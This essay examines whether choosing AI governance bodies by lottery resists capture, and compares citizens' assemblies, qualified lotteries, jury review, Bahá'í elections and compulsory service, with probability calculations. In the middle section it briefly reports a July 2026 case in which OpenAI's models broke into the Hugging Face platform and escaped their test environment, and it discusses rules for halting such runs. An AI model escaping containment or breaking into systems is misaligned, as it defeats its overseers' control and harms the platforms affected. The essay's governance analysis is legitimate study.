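Organisations set up AI ethics boards to review whether their use of AI is ethical. Critics accuse companies of using such boards for "ethicswashing", which means trying to look responsible without changing anything. In *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*, Conti and Seele (2023) propose filling the boards through "qualified informed lotteries". Their two-step model combines random selection of members with stakeholder deliberation like that used in citizens' assemblies. They intend the model for both public and private organisations and want it to reduce lobbying and the industry's influence over the boards.

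How well a qualified lottery resists capture depends heavily on who passes the test or gets a nomination. Suppose an ethics board has 15 seats, like the example board, and 20% of the qualified people have ties to one company. A draw then has about a 0.4% chance of giving those people a majority of eight or more. If the test favours industry experience and their share rises to 40%, the chance is about 21%. A company that helps to write the test could therefore greatly increase its chance of a majority, even if the draw itself is honest.

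Another weakness is that a company could still ignore or abolish a board whose members it hadn't picked. Conti and Seele argue that earlier reforms failed because they were top-down and left everything to experts, and that public participation would give a board's decisions more legitimacy. That might make a board more embarrassing to ignore, but it wouldn't give the members a right to see documents or delay a product.

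*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes citizens' assemblies and government by lot in response to a broader worry, raised in a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. They fear that once AI can replace human labour, powerful people will have no incentive to invest in everyone else, much as rulers with oil money can ignore their citizens. Assemblies and government by lot would give people a formal say that didn't depend on the value of their work. But rulers who no longer needed workers would have less reason to obey an assembly, so it would probably need its legal powers before AI could replace those workers.

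### Which questions to give to citizens and which to experts

These proposals would give randomly chosen people quite different kinds of work. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks and argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to only some of them.

Assemblies are good at answering questions about values, such as how much risk a society should accept and for what benefits. These questions call for judgement about what people want, and they usually aren't urgent. Xiyue cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into specific policies while arguing about who should bear the costs.

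Assemblies are poorly suited to investigating technical incidents. The work has to be fast, it takes specialised knowledge, and sharing the details with a large group could be dangerous. For instance, a description of how a model got past a security system might help someone else repeat it.

Emergencies are harder, because someone must act quickly and the public still has a claim to decide what the authorities may do. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set the limits of emergency action in advance, so that officials could act at once within them. Afterwards, citizens could review whether the institutions had behaved legitimately. Reviewing institutions is the remaining task that suits an assembly, because it means comparing what officials did with rules that citizens helped to write.

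The July 2026 case described in the previous section, in which OpenAI's models broke into the Hugging Face platform, shows how engineers and citizens chosen by lot might divide the work. Engineers would have had to find out how the models escaped and whether any were still active. Citizens could have decided beforehand that such an escape requires the company to stop the training run, and judged months later whether the company stopped it soon enough.

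Halting a training run in an emergency is therefore probably the wrong job for the example board's 15 randomly chosen members. They could instead adopt a rule in advance. For example, the rule could require officials to stop any run in which a model leaves its test environment, and allow only the board to let the run restart. The members would then have time to hear evidence before voting on a restart.

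This division is sensible, but it moves some of the power to whoever decides that an emergency has begun. If the company's own engineers decide, they can avoid a halt by calling an escape a software fault. Values and facts are also hard to separate. A citizen who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of disaster but not a one-in-a-hundred risk can't decide until an expert estimates the risk, and AI experts' estimates differ enormously. An assembly would need to hear from experts who disagree, and someone other than the company should choose them.

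Another option is election by jury, in which a randomly drawn jury interviews candidates for a post and then votes on them. The jurors have to judge who seems competent and honest, but they don't need to understand the technical work. This method could fill seats that require knowledge a plain lottery is unlikely to provide. If one adult in 10,000 knows how to train a large model, a randomly drawn board of 15 has about a 0.15% chance of including at least one of them. But candidates in a jury election normally put themselves forward, so the method doesn't keep out power-seekers who are good at interviews.

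### Designs that don't use a lottery

Some of the main alternatives to choosing members by lot try to keep power from concentrating by dividing control among governments, investors or appointed experts. Ordinary people can also serve without a lottery, as residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1976.

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for splicing the genetic material of one species into another, and the mayor feared a plague. The city set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. City officials appointed the members instead of drawing lots. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead under safeguards that closely resembled those scientists had recommended at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) offers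 the board as a model for AI and credits the board's clear rules with attracting the biotechnology companies that later settled in the city.

The case is decent evidence that ordinary people can handle a frightening technical subject if they have enough time. It's weaker evidence that the rules attracted the companies, because Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were already there. It also doesn't show how well lay members resist capture, because their conclusions were close to the scientists' original position. The board may have reached the right answer independently or relied on the scientists who explained the subject.

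William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has proposed that a coalition of governments develop artificial general intelligence together. Each government could then watch the others, and no single country would control the result. But governments would choose the people in charge, so a party or leader that came to dominate the strongest member could gain a great deal of influence over the project without having to capture anything else.

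Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would spread ownership instead. In his model of open global investment, people and institutions around the world can buy shares in the companies that develop AI, which continue to operate under government rules. But wealthy investors can buy more shares and therefore more influence. Bostrom doesn't present the model as ideal, but mainly argues that it may be better than alternatives such as a secret project run by one government. It's also close to how companies already work, so it could start sooner than a global assembly. However, a company can sell shares to the public while its founders keep most of the votes, as Anthropic's listing shows.

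*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, asks who could stop an AI laboratory and describes an appointed body with five seats. A body that small could meet within hours, and its members could be experts, so it avoids Xiyue's main objections to using an assembly in an emergency. But if it decides by simple majority, someone who wants to control it needs only three of its members. Whoever makes the appointments might get those three without pressuring anyone, by choosing candidates who already agree with them.

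### The proposals compared

| Design | Who takes part | Who convenes or runs it | What it would do | Binding or advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global assembly (Landemore and colleagues) | Randomly selected people, with local assemblies alongside | UN commissions it; separate stakeholder groups design and run it | Agree on limits for AI and a bill of rights | Advisory unless governments adopt the results |
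| Staged consultation (Landemore) | Chatbot users first, then online groups, then citizens' assemblies | AI companies at first; UN for the final assembly | Write a global constitution for AI | Advisory; costs in reputation and access |
| Assembly as witness (Landemore and Tang) | A citizens' assembly representing humanity's diversity | Independent of laboratories and national governments | Assure rivals that the others are slowing down | Works through trust, not coercion |
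| People's AI Constitution Council (Frazier) | 100 randomly selected Americans, for two years | Federal government, with a large role for CAISI | Choose three constitutions | Binding on companies that want the relevant federal contracts |
| Qualified informed lottery (Conti and Seele) | Members of an ethics board, selected by lot | The company or public body that has the board | Review the ethics of AI | Depends on the board's powers |
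| Values and review (Xiyue) | A citizens' assembly, with experts for incidents | Depends on the institution | Set values and emergency limits, then review conduct | Binding only if the law makes the limits binding |
| Lay review board (Observer) | Appointed residents | A city, in the 1976 case | Set safeguards for research | Depends on the public authority behind it |
| Coalition of governments (MacAskill) | Member governments | The governments | Develop the technology jointly | Binding on the project |
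| Open global investment (Bostrom) | Shareholders around the world | Companies, under government rules | Own the developers | Binding through company law, as far as the shares carry votes |
| Five-seat body (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | Appointed members | Whoever has the power to appoint | Say no to a laboratory | Binding only if it has legal authority to stop one |

Binding power mostly comes from an institution that already has some, such as a government that buys software or a company whose shareholders can vote. A global assembly has no such institution behind it, so it is harder for any one government to control but easier for all of them to ignore. Frazier's Council has the opposite problem. Its choices matter to companies because a government requires the constitutions it selects, and that government could drop the requirement whenever it disliked the selection.

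## Why random selection might limit capture, and where it might not

Advocates of choosing AI bodies by lot mostly assume that randomly chosen people are harder to capture than appointed or elected ones. Political theorists have debated that claim for decades, usually with legislatures in mind. A lottery clearly makes it hard to arrange in advance who gets a seat, but it is much less clear that it protects members from capture once they are seated.

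### The blind break

Oliver Dowlen, a political theorist, calls the draw a "blind break". A minister filling a seat on a regulator may want somebody competent, somebody her party likes or somebody who owes her a favour, and an outsider can't tell which reason decided it. If she draws a name from a drum instead, nobody's reasons affect which name comes out, though people still decide beforehand who goes into the drum and afterwards what powers the new member has. Dowlen (2009), in *Sorting Out Sortition*, calls this property arationality and treats it as the essential feature of sortition. Using an arational step can still be rational, because a community can have excellent reasons to want one.

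Samuel Bagg's *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022) summarises a related claim by Peter Stone, another theorist of lotteries. Any procedure that lets good reasons influence a choice also lets in bad ones, such as favouritism, so only a procedure that excludes all reasons can reliably exclude the bad ones. A lottery therefore makes sense when keeping out bad reasons matters more than using good ones.

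As an invented example, suppose an honest appointer picks a good member 80% of the time, an appointer captured by a company does so 30% of the time, and a lottery among qualified people does so 70% of the time. The lottery is then the better choice if the chance that the appointer is captured is above 20%. If the lottery drew from people who knew nothing about the job and picked a good member only 40% of the time, the chance of capture would have to be above 80% for the lottery to be better.

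*The Blind Break and the Invisible Hand, Part 1* (2013) explains that Dowlen and Stone both value sortition mainly because it protects politics from factions and corruption. A reader commenting on *The Blind Break, the Invisible Hand and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2014) objected that a simple random draw is no less rational than an election or any other method. That is true of the decision to hold a draw, and Dowlen could agree with it, but capture depends on whether anyone can steer the result.

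Stone, quoted in a review of his book *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), defines a lottery as a draw whose outcome nobody can predict from the available information. A draw that an official can predict or rig therefore isn't a lottery for that official. Even an honest draw does little good if someone controls the pool of candidates, which is partly how the Medici family dominated Florence for decades.

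### Guerrero's case for government by lot

Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers University, would go much further than Dowlen or Stone and abolish elections. According to *Lottocracy*, Boston Review's critical review of his 2024 book of the same name, he argues that most policy problems are too complex for voters to judge whether their representatives are solving them. Representatives therefore lose little by failing, and rich interests, which do pay attention, can win them over. A lottery would remove the campaigns that make politicians depend on wealthy supporters.

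Guerrero proposes replacing the US Congress with 20 legislatures, each responsible for one subject, such as water. Each would have 450 members serving three-year terms, with 150 leaving every year. (An earlier version he described in Rutgers' *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature* had 30 legislatures of 300 members.) Campaign groups and citizens would propose policies, and the more experienced members would choose which to consider. All members would then hear from experts, advocates and people affected, debate the proposals and vote.

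Service would be voluntary, and Guerrero suggests paying members at least $100,000 a year, or 1.1 times their usual income if they earn more than that. A reviewer in Boston Review doubts that this would be enough, because a small shop owner who spends three years in the capital may lose the shop, while someone living off a trust fund can easily serve.

### The chance of drawing a captured majority

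Some arithmetic on the example board shows how much protection the draw itself gives. Let q be the share of the pool that one interest has captured. That interest controls the board if the draw seats eight or more of its people, which has the probability

P = the sum, for k from 8 to 15, of C(15, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(15 − k)

C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 15 seats the captured people fill. The rest of the expression is the probability of any one such arrangement. If q is 10%, the chance of drawing exactly eight captured people is 6,435 × 0.1^8 × 0.9^7, or about 3 in 100,000. The chance of drawing nine or more adds very little.

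Larger boards are safer as long as the interest has captured less than half of the pool:

| Captured share of the pool | Board of 5 (3 needed) | Board of 15 (8 needed) | Board of 45 (23 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.003% | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 30% | 16% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 9% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% | 91% |

If an interest has captured 40% of the pool, it has about a 7 in a million chance of holding a majority in one of Guerrero's randomly selected 450-member legislatures. But once it has captured more than half of the pool, a larger board makes its majority more likely, because larger random samples tend to resemble the pool more closely.

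Random selection compares well with appointment on these numbers. If there is a 30% chance that a company has captured the minister who appoints the board, it has a 30% chance of getting all the seats it wants. A company that has captured 30% of the pool from which members are randomly drawn has only a 5% chance of getting a majority, and it has probably had to win over thousands of people instead of one.

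The protection is weaker when a faction only wants to prevent a halt and three seats are empty. The faction then needs just five of the 12 filled seats, and at q = 30%, the chance of drawing at least five is 28%.

The formula also assumes that the draws are independent, so that seating one captured person doesn't change the chance that the next is captured. Suppose the organisers save on travel by drawing three towns and then five people from each, and one laboratory employs nearly everyone in 30% of the towns. The laboratory gets its majority if two of the three towns are its own, which happens 22% of the time instead of 5%. (Drawing individuals from a very small pool has the opposite effect, because each captured person who gets a seat leaves fewer behind.)

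Uncertainty about q, the captured share, also matters. If q is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the average is still 30%, but the chance of a captured majority is 25%. An official who reassured the public with a risk calculated from the average alone would understate the danger by a factor of five.

In *Accidental Politicians* (2011), Alessandro Pluchino and colleagues simulated a parliament on a computer. Each legislator has one score for how much their proposals benefit themselves and another for how much those proposals benefit society. Members of the two parties mostly follow their party, while randomly chosen independents judge each proposal for themselves. With no independents, the larger party passes almost everything it wants, including proposals that do society little good. With only independents, the laws that pass are better, but few pass. The share of proposals passed, multiplied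 by the average benefit to society of those passed, is highest with a mix of party members and independents.

The model's assumptions include much of what an advocate of sortition would need to prove. Its independents never form a faction, rely on biased advisers or take a bribe, and each proposal has a known benefit to society. The model is a decent argument for adding independent members to a body that parties control, but it can't show that people chosen by lot would stay independent.

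### Bribery after the draw

These probabilities apply at the moment the names are drawn. Once the names are public, a briber has to win over only eight members, rather than a large share of a pool of thousands. At q = 30%, the example board typically starts with four or five captured members, so the briber needs three or four more.

A commenter on the forum post *Could randomly choosing people to serve as representatives lead to better government?* estimated that if a randomly chosen body of 500 picked the US president and somebody leaked the names, interest groups would spend roughly $30 million on each member, based on what they spent on the 2024 election. The post's author, an advocate of sortition, worried less about lobbying than about bribery, and suggested that police run constant sting operations on the members.

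*Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (Landa and Pevnick, 2020) describes how random selection could worsen the revolving door, in which officials favour an industry and later take jobs in it. Elected politicians who want another term can't help a company too openly at their voters' expense. A member chosen by lot will leave office whatever happens, so selling influence may be the best way to profit from being selected. A company can buy that influence legally, without making an offer, if it becomes known for giving good jobs to former members who helped it.

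Bagg thinks the revolving door is mostly a problem for career officials, who depend on a small professional community for their reputation and their next job. Randomly selected citizens don't, so a company would have to influence them with cash or threats, which police can detect much more easily than a vague hope of future employment.

Which side is right probably depends on how long members serve. A lorry driver who spends a week on a jury has little reason to expect a job from an AI laboratory. Someone who has spent three years learning about AI is more competent to govern it, but is also employable in the industry and therefore easier to reward. A rich company can also invent an advisory post for nearly anyone.

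The good behaviour of existing citizens' assemblies doesn't show that random selection would limit capture in a body that governs AI. As Landa and Pevnick point out, most of these assemblies only give advice, so there has been little reason to corrupt their members. People would try much harder to corrupt an assembly that could stop a laboratory from training its next model.

### Ways to make bribery harder, and what they cost

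#### Large panels

With a larger panel, a briber has to approach more people, any of whom might go to the police. Suppose that each member who gets an offer has a 10% chance of reporting it and otherwise accepts. A briber could then buy eight members of the example board without being reported 43% of the time (0.9^8), but could buy 23 members of a board of 45 only 9% of the time. But a large panel costs more to run, and its members have less reason to study the evidence because each vote matters less. It also does little to limit the influence a company gains from a reputation for hiring former members, because there is no offer to report.

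#### Short terms

*Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) proposes large juries that meet briefly and choose between options put forward by elected legislators. It warns that existing designs for randomly selected bodies could become as insular and corrupt as the legislatures they are meant to improve on. Lobbyists have less time to build relationships with jurors whose service ends within weeks.

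Landa and Pevnick argue that this mostly replaces one kind of capture with another. The shorter the term, the more members rely on permanent officials, and the easier it is for an official who dislikes a decision to wait until those members leave. If the example board ordered a halt in the last month of its term, its staff could spend that month asking for clarification while the training run finished. Longer terms would reduce the officials' power but give companies more time to build relationships with members.

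#### Late draws

Organisers could also wait until just before the vote to choose the voters. Suppose they draw 60 people, train them all for three months, and then, on the morning of the decision, draw the 15 who will vote. Someone who had bribed eight of the 60, enough for a majority of the 15, would have only about a 2.5 in a million chance of all eight being drawn. To have an even chance of a majority, the briber would need to bribe 30 people. If each again has a 10% chance of reporting the offer, there is only a 4% chance that nobody reports it.

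This seems like the most promising of the four remedies, but it is expensive because the organisers pay and train 60 people, only 15 of whom vote. It also adds a second lottery for sceptics to check, and it suits scheduled decisions, such as whether to approve a release, much better than emergencies.

#### Secrecy

A secret ballot makes it harder for buyers to check that members have delivered the votes they sold. A reader's comment on *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024) points out that a secret ballot helps less if the debates are public, because lobbyists can reward members for saying what the lobbyists want to hear.

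A company can also get around a secret ballot by paying for the result. Suppose it tells all 15 members that each will get a $1 million job if the training run goes ahead. A member's own vote changes the result only when the other 14 split seven to seven. If each of the other 14 is equally likely to vote either way, this happens 21% of the time, so voting for the run is worth about $210,000 to each member in expected payment, not $1 million. The secret ballot weakens the bribe and makes it more expensive, since the company has to reward everyone, but a rich company might still think it worthwhile.

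Bagg notes that courts already protect jurors with anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial. A board could use the same protections for a single decision, but keeping 15 names secret for two years would be much harder. Anonymity would also prevent journalists from finding out that a member owns shares in the laboratory.

### Members whom nobody can vote out

Landa and Pevnick object more broadly that giving power to randomly chosen people separates power from accountability. An elected representative has far more influence over a decision than an ordinary voter, but has to face the voters again. Members chosen by lot have similar influence but don't have to face an election. Landa and Pevnick accept that elections work badly in many ways, but think elections at least limit how far representatives can go against the public.

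An advocate of sortition might rely on members' sense of duty. Many members would probably behave well, but those who stay honest give up whatever the company would have paid them, and each can see that one more member taking the money won't destroy the system. The law could punish members who abuse their position, as many historical systems did. But then people who dislike risk might refuse to serve, and those who accepted might be unusually confident or fond of fame. Compelling everyone to serve would solve that problem but restrict personal freedom in a way that Landa and Pevnick compare to *The Hunger Games*.

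Another possible safeguard is that the members resemble the public, so a law that is good for most of them should be good for most people. That works for a question such as the level of sales tax. But holding office gives members some interests the public doesn't share, so their resemblance to the public doesn't stop them from raising their own salaries or doing a favour for an industry that will reward only them.

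The political theorists Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati defend elections on different grounds in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), which Boston Review's reviewer draws on. By choosing between parties and programmes, voters limit what representatives can do until the next election. Under Guerrero's system, the 99.997% of citizens not serving at a given time would have no direct influence on policy. They could march or write letters, but Guerrero assumes that most people know too little to judge policy, so it's hard to see why the members should listen to them.

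Guerrero replies by separating moral from political accountability, as Greene (2026) explains in her review of his book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He argues that moral accountability is the valuable kind and that officials can have it without elections. Greene objects that political accountability often encourages moral accountability. She also thinks he overlooks the benefits of political competition, since an organised opposition has reason to look for mistakes that a cooperative assembly might miss.

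Advocates of sortition also point to rotation, because new members can reverse their predecessors' decisions and perhaps punish them for corruption. This could work well for many AI rules, including safety standards that companies have to meet every year. Rotation helps less with decisions that nobody can undo. For example, once a model has been released for anyone to download, a later board can forbid further releases but can't recall that model.

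The accountability objection is weaker for AI governing bodies than for legislatures, because the public doesn't elect most AI governing bodies now. Anthropic's trustees choose one another, and so do the OpenAI Foundation's directors. Replacing some of them with people chosen by lot wouldn't take a vote away from the public. Appointed members may have to please someone who can reappoint them, but this is a safeguard only if that person is honest, and is otherwise a route to capture. The objection would apply in full to a randomly selected national AI legislature that took over the powers of an elected one.

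### Staff, experts and whoever sets the agenda

Even members who refuse every bribe may do what a company wants if it controls what they hear. New members need someone to explain the existing rules and the likely effects of changing them. Landa and Pevnick expect them to depend on civil servants or lobbyists, and doubt that a training course would help enough, since someone has to run it and decide what it covers. Bagg agrees, and adds that if a country created a legislature by lot, its facilitators would become powerful political figures and obvious targets for capture.

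The problem is especially serious for AI because so much of the knowledge is inside the companies. Guerrero suggests drawing experts at random from a database, with experienced members overseeing the process. But like any lottery, this one would tend to reproduce the makeup of its pool. If 60% of the people in the database have ties to AI laboratories, they will hold a majority in a random draw of five experts 68% of the time.

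An interest group could also win by controlling which proposals the members consider. Boston Review's reviewer argues that mostly special interests would have the time and money to write detailed proposals for a legislature on water quality. A company facing strict rules could submit dozens of milder alternatives to keep the members busy.

Limiting a random body to a veto doesn't remove this problem. The political theorist John McCormick has proposed a randomly chosen panel that could veto one act of Congress during its one-year term. Landa and Pevnick reply that Congress could split a programme into many small bills, so that losing one hardly mattered. A laboratory could similarly avoid the example board by dividing a large training project into runs each too small to need the board's attention.

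Terrill Bouricius, another advocate of sortition, would divide the work among several randomly chosen bodies. One would set the agenda, others would propose and draft laws, and a jury would vote by secret ballot. Two more would write the rules of procedure and handle complaints. This is an improvement because a company would have to influence several groups instead of one. But the bodies would all need staff, and if the same office served all of them, that office would be the obvious first target.

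Sortition also wastes skill. Boston Review's reviewer notes that 54% of Americans read at a sixth-grade level, and doubts that they could learn to evaluate conflicting experts within a three-year term. Those who did learn would then leave and take their experience with them. Bagg thinks ordinary people can handle complicated political questions in the right setting, but he worries that lawmaking covers so many connected subjects that even very able people would need years of training.

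Letting experts decide wouldn't solve the problem in AI, since so many of them have ties to the companies a board would oversee. Landa and Pevnick's case against lotteries is about incentives, and their worry would remain even if every citizen were equally competent.

### A narrower job for randomly chosen people

Bagg would address these problems by giving random panels a smaller task. He thinks they are good at resisting capture because nobody can influence who gets a seat, members don't have political careers to protect, and they don't share the habits and blind spots of the political class. A legislature chosen by lot loses these advantages because its members need so much preparation from people who might mislead them. A panel that answers one well-defined question needs only a few days of preparation, so it could keep these advantages.

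He proposes citizen oversight juries, which would work roughly like this:

1. An outside group challenges an official decision, or the law automatically sends certain decisions for review, such as approvals of very large mergers.
2. Organisers draw a jury from the whole population. Service is compulsory and lasts at most a few weeks.
3. One side argues that the officials favoured a private interest over the public's, and another defends the decision. Each presents its own evidence, so the jurors don't depend on one supposedly neutral briefing.
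4. The jurors decide whether the challengers have met a standard of proof that the law sets in advance.
5. If they have, the jury overturns the decision or sends it to judges, experts or legislators for another look.

Bagg expects the threat of review to limit capture even more than the reviews themselves, because officials who know that a jury might examine a decision have a reason not to favour anyone. Similarly, Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone (2013), in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, see randomly chosen citizens as most useful when they act as impartial guardians of a democratic system.

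For AI, such a jury might decide whether a regulator had approved a model after ignoring its own test results, or had halted one laboratory for something it let another do. Those questions are much easier for a nurse or an electrician to answer in two weeks than whether the model was safe, which the jury wouldn't have to decide. But if the test results are confidential and only the laboratory understands them, the challengers may lose even when they are right. They would need access to the documents and enough money to hire their own experts.

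Landa and Pevnick would accept a different limited role for a randomly chosen group, which would study a question and publish its opinion. Voters could use that opinion to judge their politicians, particularly when it differed from existing policy. They think people should take such findings seriously without deferring to them, because the more the public defers to a panel, the more reason others have to corrupt it. An advisory panel on AI would therefore be relatively safe from bribery, but a laboratory could ignore it.

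Bagg worries most that another body with the power to overturn decisions will protect the status quo. In AI, the effect would depend on which decisions the jury could review. If laboratories may train models unless an official stops them, a jury that can overturn the official's order gives them a second chance to continue. Critics would get a second chance to stop the training if laboratories needed permission before they started and the jury could cancel it.

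## Rules against seeking or volunteering for office

A lottery stops people from arranging a seat for themselves, but it can't help much if the pool is full of people who badly want one. Plato gave the classic argument for keeping such people out in the *Republic*, which Paul Shorey translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930). In the first book, a character called Thrasymachus insists that rulers enjoy office because they profit from it. Socrates answers roughly as follows:

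1. A skill benefits the people it serves. Medicine makes the patient healthy, and the doctor's fee is a separate matter.
2. Ruling therefore benefits the ruled, and nobody takes on other people's troubles without a wage. The wage can be money, honour or a penalty for refusing.
3. Good people don't want to rule for money or honour, so only a penalty will move them. The chief penalty is having to live under someone worse.
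4. In a city of good people, everyone would compete to stay out of office as hard as people now compete to get in.

Later in the dialogue, in a passage that the website Contextus reproduces, Socrates says that office-holders should not be "lovers of rule", because such people fight each other for power and ruin the city. He would compel people to hold office if they understand government and prefer another kind of life.

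The third step is the weak one. Many decent people like honour, or want an office because they hope to do good. Reluctance doesn't make anyone good either, since lazy and frightened people also avoid office. Plato didn't rely on reluctance alone, and also required a long education before anyone could rule. People who want power are probably more common among those who ask for it than among everyone else. This weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough for designing a board.

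### The share of power-seekers among volunteers

Suppose 10,000 people are eligible for the example board and 5% of them, or 500, are power-seekers. If 60% of the power-seekers volunteer, against 5% of everyone else, the pool contains 300 power-seekers and 475 others. Power-seekers then make up about 39% of the volunteers:

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.030 / 0.0775 ≈ 0.39

The result depends on how much more likely power-seekers are to volunteer than other people. This example assumes they are 12 times as likely. If they were only twice as likely (10% against 5%), they would make up just under 10% of the pool of volunteers, and a rule against volunteering would matter much less. These rates are invented, though experiments have measured some traits of people who seek office.

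Self-selection can also undermine a statistical argument for lotteries. According to *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (2020), if 5% of a population want a dictatorship, they would get at least half the seats in a randomly drawn parliament of 22 only about twice in a billion draws. That calculation assumes a draw from the whole population. If the supporters of dictatorship volunteered at the rates above and organisers drew only from volunteers, the chance would be about 19%.

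Power-seekers are less united than supporters of dictatorship, because each wants control for himself. Eight of them on the example board might spend their time obstructing one another. A high share of power-seekers is probably more dangerous when the board picks its leaders than when it votes.

### Elections without candidates

The Bahá'í faith has held elections without candidates since at least the 1920s. The Universal House of Justice's *Electoral Process* describes three stages. Members of each national community elect delegates at local conventions, and the delegates elect a nine-member National Spiritual Assembly. The members of all these assemblies then elect the nine members of the Universal House of Justice, the faith's world governing body. Each elector prays and then writes nine names on a secret ballot, as the Bahá'í newsletter One Country explains. Nobody nominates candidates,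 campaigns or makes pledges.

Some of the reasons appear in the Universal House of Justice's *The Sanctity and Nature of Bahá’í Elections* (1989), a compilation of letters and memoranda. Shoghi Effendi, who led the faith from 1921 to 1957, believed that nominations lead to parties and let strong personalities dominate. He wanted believers to discuss what qualities the office needs without naming anyone. According to a 1988 memorandum, voters also learn to distinguish people who are well known for their service from people who show off to attract votes.

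These rules forbid trying to win other people's votes, but they don't forbid wanting the office. A 1938 letter lets believers vote for themselves if they sincerely think they are qualified, and a 1939 letter allows re-election.

Elections like these need voters who know one another. The 1988 memorandum acknowledges that worthy people will lose because few voters have heard of them. Millions of people electing an AI regulator this way would probably choose celebrities and incumbents, but a few hundred AI safety researchers might choose better.

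Hidden campaigning is harder to deal with, and banning open campaigns can make it more effective. Suppose 100 researchers elect the example board, each writing down 15 names. Eighty of them vote sincerely and spread their 1,200 votes over 200 people, an average of six each. The other 20 work for one laboratory and privately agree on the same 15 names, so each of those people gets 20 votes. The laboratory wins a majority of the board unless at least eight other people get more than 20 votes. In an ordinary election, rivals who noticed the laboratory's slate could organise their own, but under the ban honest researchers would have to break the rules to do so.

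Bahá'í communities have also had members who campaigned for office. A 1971 letter in the compilation mentions "inexperienced or immature" members who electioneer "either openly or secretly", and asks others to help end the practice through administrative channels. The compilation is good evidence of what the rules are, but it doesn't show how common electioneering was, and it is much weaker evidence that the rules keep ambitious people out. Bahá'í voters also share a religious reason for following the rules, which the staff of competing AI companies lack.

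### Nomination by others

Another form of the rule lets people into the pool only if somebody else nominates them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests something close to this for an AI laboratory's oversight board: a randomly selected group would "elect" members from a list of nominees. A laboratory would find it hard to pack the random group, but somebody still has to draw up the list, and a power-seeker can ask a friend for a nomination. Requiring nominations from several unconnected organisations would make this harder, but it would also favour people with many contacts.

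A related rule stops selectors from choosing themselves, and it applies to the committee that picks leaders for the internet's main standards body. It would disrupt Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation, where sitting members choose who serves. Selectors could get around the rule by trading favours, with each supporting the other for a different post. The rule is therefore stronger if the selectors disband after making their choice and can't take any post under the new board for several years.

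### Compulsory service

Jury duty is the most familiar system that selects people whether or not they want to serve. The jury statute in the U.S. Code (2009) obliges citizens to serve in federal courts when summoned. Someone who ignores a summons without good cause can face a fine of up to $1,000, three days in jail or community service. The same penalties apply to anyone who lies on the qualification form to avoid serving or to get onto a jury.

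A court can excuse someone from jury service for "undue hardship or extreme inconvenience", but only for as long as it considers necessary, after which it summons the person again or puts the name back in the draw. Most district courts also give permanent excuses on request to certain groups, which may include people over 70, according to U.S. Courts' *Juror Qualifications, Exemptions and Excuses*. Full-time public officials can't serve even if they want to. An AI board could similarly exclude employees of AI laboratories.

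People cannot volunteer for jury service. Douglas County, Kansas, states this rule on its website, and AZ Court Help's *Why can I not volunteer to serve as a juror* states it for courts in Arizona.

In 1975, a court in Georgia was short of jurors for a bank robbery trial, so a clerk telephoned people who had just finished a month of jury service and asked whether they would do more. Three who agreed sat on the jury that convicted the defendant, Z. T. Kennedy. In *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Z. T. Kennedy, Defendant-appellant*, Judge Goldberg (1977) ruled for an appeals court that this broke the jury statute. He wrote that the original draw had been random, but asking for volunteers within the group made the result non-random, because "a volunteer is not a random selectee." The conviction stood, partly because Kennedy's lawyer had not filed the sworn statement that the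 statute requires.

In *United States v. Branscome* (1982), another federal court, in the Eastern District of Virginia, applied the same reasoning to volunteers on a grand jury, the body that decides whether to bring charges. The judge added that letting people screen themselves would undermine the idea of jury service as a duty every citizen shares.

Neither case showed that volunteers make worse jurors. Goldberg found no evidence that the three volunteers had made Kennedy's jury unrepresentative, and the appeals court in OpenJurist's *United States v. S Branscome* found none that volunteer grand jurors came disproportionately from particular groups. Few people become jurors to gain power. The jury system is better evidence that a large country can make service compulsory with fairly mild penalties, at least when the service is short. The statute normally requires no more than 30 days of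 trial jury service in two years. A two-year term on an AI board would be a much greater burden, so members would need good pay and a right to return to their old jobs.

Citizens' assemblies usually don't compel people to serve. Organisers send out random invitations and draw the panel from the people who accept, a group that *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) calls the "pool of volunteers". Few people accept. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that because refusing is so easy, the people who serve may not represent the population. In Goldberg's view, a court that drew names at random and then let people opt in or out at will would violate the statute.

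### Feigned reluctance

When open ambition counts against people, ambitious people have a reason to hide it. Hiding it can work well under a nomination system, because nominators judge character and may be impressed by modesty. In a compulsory draw, neither feigned reluctance nor praise from friends changes a person's chance of selection.

The table applies this to the 10,000 eligible people in the earlier example. All the rates are invented.

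| How the pool forms | Power-seekers | Others | Share who are power-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People volunteer | 300 | 475 | 39% |
| Others nominate them, and half of the 300 power-seekers who would have volunteered get a friend to do it | 150 | 475 | 24% |
| Compulsory draw, but 70% of the others get excused | 500 | 2,850 | 15% |
| Compulsory draw, and 10% of the others get excused | 500 | 8,550 | 5.5% |

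The third row shows how a compulsory draw can fail. Power-seekers don't ask to be excused, so when other people can easily get out of serving, power-seekers make up a larger share of those who remain. Anyone who wants to weaken the rule could therefore lobby for generous exemptions without changing the draw itself.

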